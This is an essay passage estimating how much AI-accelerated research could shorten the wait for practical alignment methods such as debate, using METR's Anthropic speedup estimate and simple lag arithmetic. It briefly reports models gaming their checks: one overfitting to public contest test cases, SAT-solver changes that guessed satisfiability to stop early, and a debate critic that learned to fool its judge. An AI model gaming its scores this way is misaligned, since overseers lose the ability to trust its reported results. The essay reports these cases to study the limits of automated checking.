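AI models have begun to do similar work on one of the idealized alignment methods. In 2026 ARC held the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to estimate the average outputs of random neural networks accurately with little computation. One entrant left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to language models. The models started from ARC's cumulant method and ruled out 69 other approaches. The list of those approaches could save later researchers a lot of time.

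The models needed supervision here too. One improved its score by fitting its program to the public test cases, which the entrant discovered only after noticing a sudden jump in the score. Three scripts also miscalculated the bias of the estimates, which reversed at least one conclusion.

The final entry contributed little to ARC's larger aim of doing without sampling. On networks with 32 layers, the best purely deductive version had about 17 times the squared error of an improved form of sampling, so the models built the entry around sampling. The contest scored error and computation, so a program could do well without explaining anything about the network.

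### New theorems can start new waits

AI models also proved many new theorems in 2026, but few of these made an existing method practical. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, shows that certain approximations are infeasible to compute, which saves people from looking for them but doesn't produce a program. The new 3-SAT algorithm is galactic, so it is another in-principle solution that nobody can use.

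These theorems are still relevant to the lag because they show that models can now produce new ideas. In 2025, SATLUTION's models could carry out a plan but needed people to supply the strategy. Most earlier lags ended only after somebody had a new idea, so a model that can produce ideas could save far more time than one that only writes code.

### How much faster is research already?

The best public estimate for a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

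METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the new pace equals roughly two at the old one.

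The estimate depends on choices made in the analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The result was higher than some experts had predicted. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz,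 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

The index measures how quickly Claude models improve on tests with clear answers. Nobody has measured how much faster researchers can now turn an idealized method into a practical one. A company with huge computing power and thousands of automatic tests probably gains more from AI than a small group of alignment theorists does, so a factor of two may be too high for the theorists.

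### What a speedup does to a 30-year lag

Suppose that debate, proposed in 2018, has a lag of 30 years, which is shorter than six of the eight earlier lags. It would become practical in 2048, so 22 years of work remain at the old pace. If AI made all of this work five times as fast, it would take 4.4 years.

Some of the work probably can't be sped up. If a share *f* of it continues at the old pace and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the remaining time in years is

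$$T = 22\left(f + \frac{1-f}{s}\right).$$

With *f* = ¼ and *s* = 5, the slow part takes 5.5 years and the rest takes 3.3, for a total of 8.8 years. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the lag would still be 5.5 years. The table shows the same calculation for the shortest and the median lag among the earlier cases.

| Lag from 2018 | Years left in 2026 | All work 2 times as fast | All work 5 times as fast | 5 times as fast, except for a quarter |
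|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years (shortest) | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 years | 22 | 11 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 44.5 years (median) | 36.5 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 14.6 |

Experiments with people are slow. To learn whether debate helps human judges, for example, researchers have to wait for the judges to read the debates at human speed. Tests on computers also take time. Each round of SATLUTION's testing lasted up to 83 minutes, the time limit for a single formula, however quickly the models had written the code. It can also take years of use before people have good reason to rely on a system whose failures are rare but serious.

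A large speedup on one task can therefore make little difference to a whole project. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual work in translating verified material between two proof languages, while METR estimates a speedup of about twofold in Anthropic's overall progress. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's post about Anthropic's speedup argues that if half of the work isn't coding, and extra code can't substitute for it, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output.

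On the other hand, the speedup may keep growing. If it were twofold in the first year and doubled every year after that, 22 years of work would take three and a half years, provided that none of it had to stay at the old pace.

All of these figures treat the lag as a fixed amount of work. That is reasonable when a method mainly needs engineering, as with Claude's software proofs or the improvement of SAT solvers after Chaff, but not when it is missing one idea, which a model might find next month or not for decades.

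### Would that be soon enough?

Some forecasts put general AI only a few years away. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

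Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a short trend is risky, and AI companies' leaders have an interest in making their technology sound close. But METR's measurements give these forecasts more support than they had a year ago.

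With a 30-year lag and a fivefold speedup, debate would become practical around 2031, or around 2035 if a quarter of the work continued at the old pace. Both dates are later than Legg's and Hassabis's. Finishing the remaining 22 years of work by the end of 2027 would require a speedup of about 20. Finishing it in three years would require a speedup of a little over seven, and would be impossible at any speedup if more than about 14% of the work had to continue at the old pace.

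If the lag is only 12 years, the remaining work would take two years at twice the old speed. That would be within Hassabis's range but later than Legg's date.

### Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer

In SATLUTION, Claude's proofs and the estimation contest, the models had a program that could check their work. Yu and colleagues call SATLUTION's checker "not optional but foundational", and people had to write it. In an early trial without human-written rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers. Some of the models' changes made a solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early. Yu and colleagues hid the official competition score for the first 33 cycles so that the models would improve the solver in general instead of exploiting the scoring rule.

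A reasonable scoring method doesn't guarantee progress. Zhang and colleagues ran the same search twice with the same expert-written scoring method. One run produced a solver that could handle formulas with 2,560 variables, and the other stalled at 640.

Alignment researchers have no reliable way to check for most of what they want. The critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment learned to fool its judge, and a model doing research on debate could find a training method that raises the judge's score without making the answers more honest. Claude's proofs about software depended on a precise statement of what to prove, which came from fuzz tests that programmers had written. Nobody has written tests like these to check whether an AI system pursues what its users intend.

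Some parts of the problem allow automatic checks. A computer-checked proof would probably have exposed the mistake in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem. Researchers can compare ARC's estimates with long sampling runs, at least for events that aren't too rare. AI will probably speed up these parts first. Work on human judges and on choosing goals would then make up most of the remaining wait, and the share that stays slow may be more than a quarter.

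### Capabilities speed up too

AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose general AI is 10 years away at the old pace and a practical alignment method is 22 years away, so the method comes 12 years too late. If both kinds of research become five times as fast, general AI arrives in 2 years and the method in 4.4. The delay shrinks to 2.4 years, but AI systems improve as much in that time as they would have in 12 years at the old pace.

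In this example, the alignment method comes first only if AI speeds up alignment research more than 2.2 times as much as capabilities research. At the moment, capabilities research seems more likely to get the larger speedup, because it has far more tests with clear answers. METR's finding is about capabilities, so on its own it is a reason to expect less time for alignment.

AI companies could change the ratio by using more of their models and computing power for alignment. Slowing capabilities research would also work, since halving its pace changes the ratio as much as doubling the pace of alignment research. There is little public information about how companies divide their resources now. According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion.
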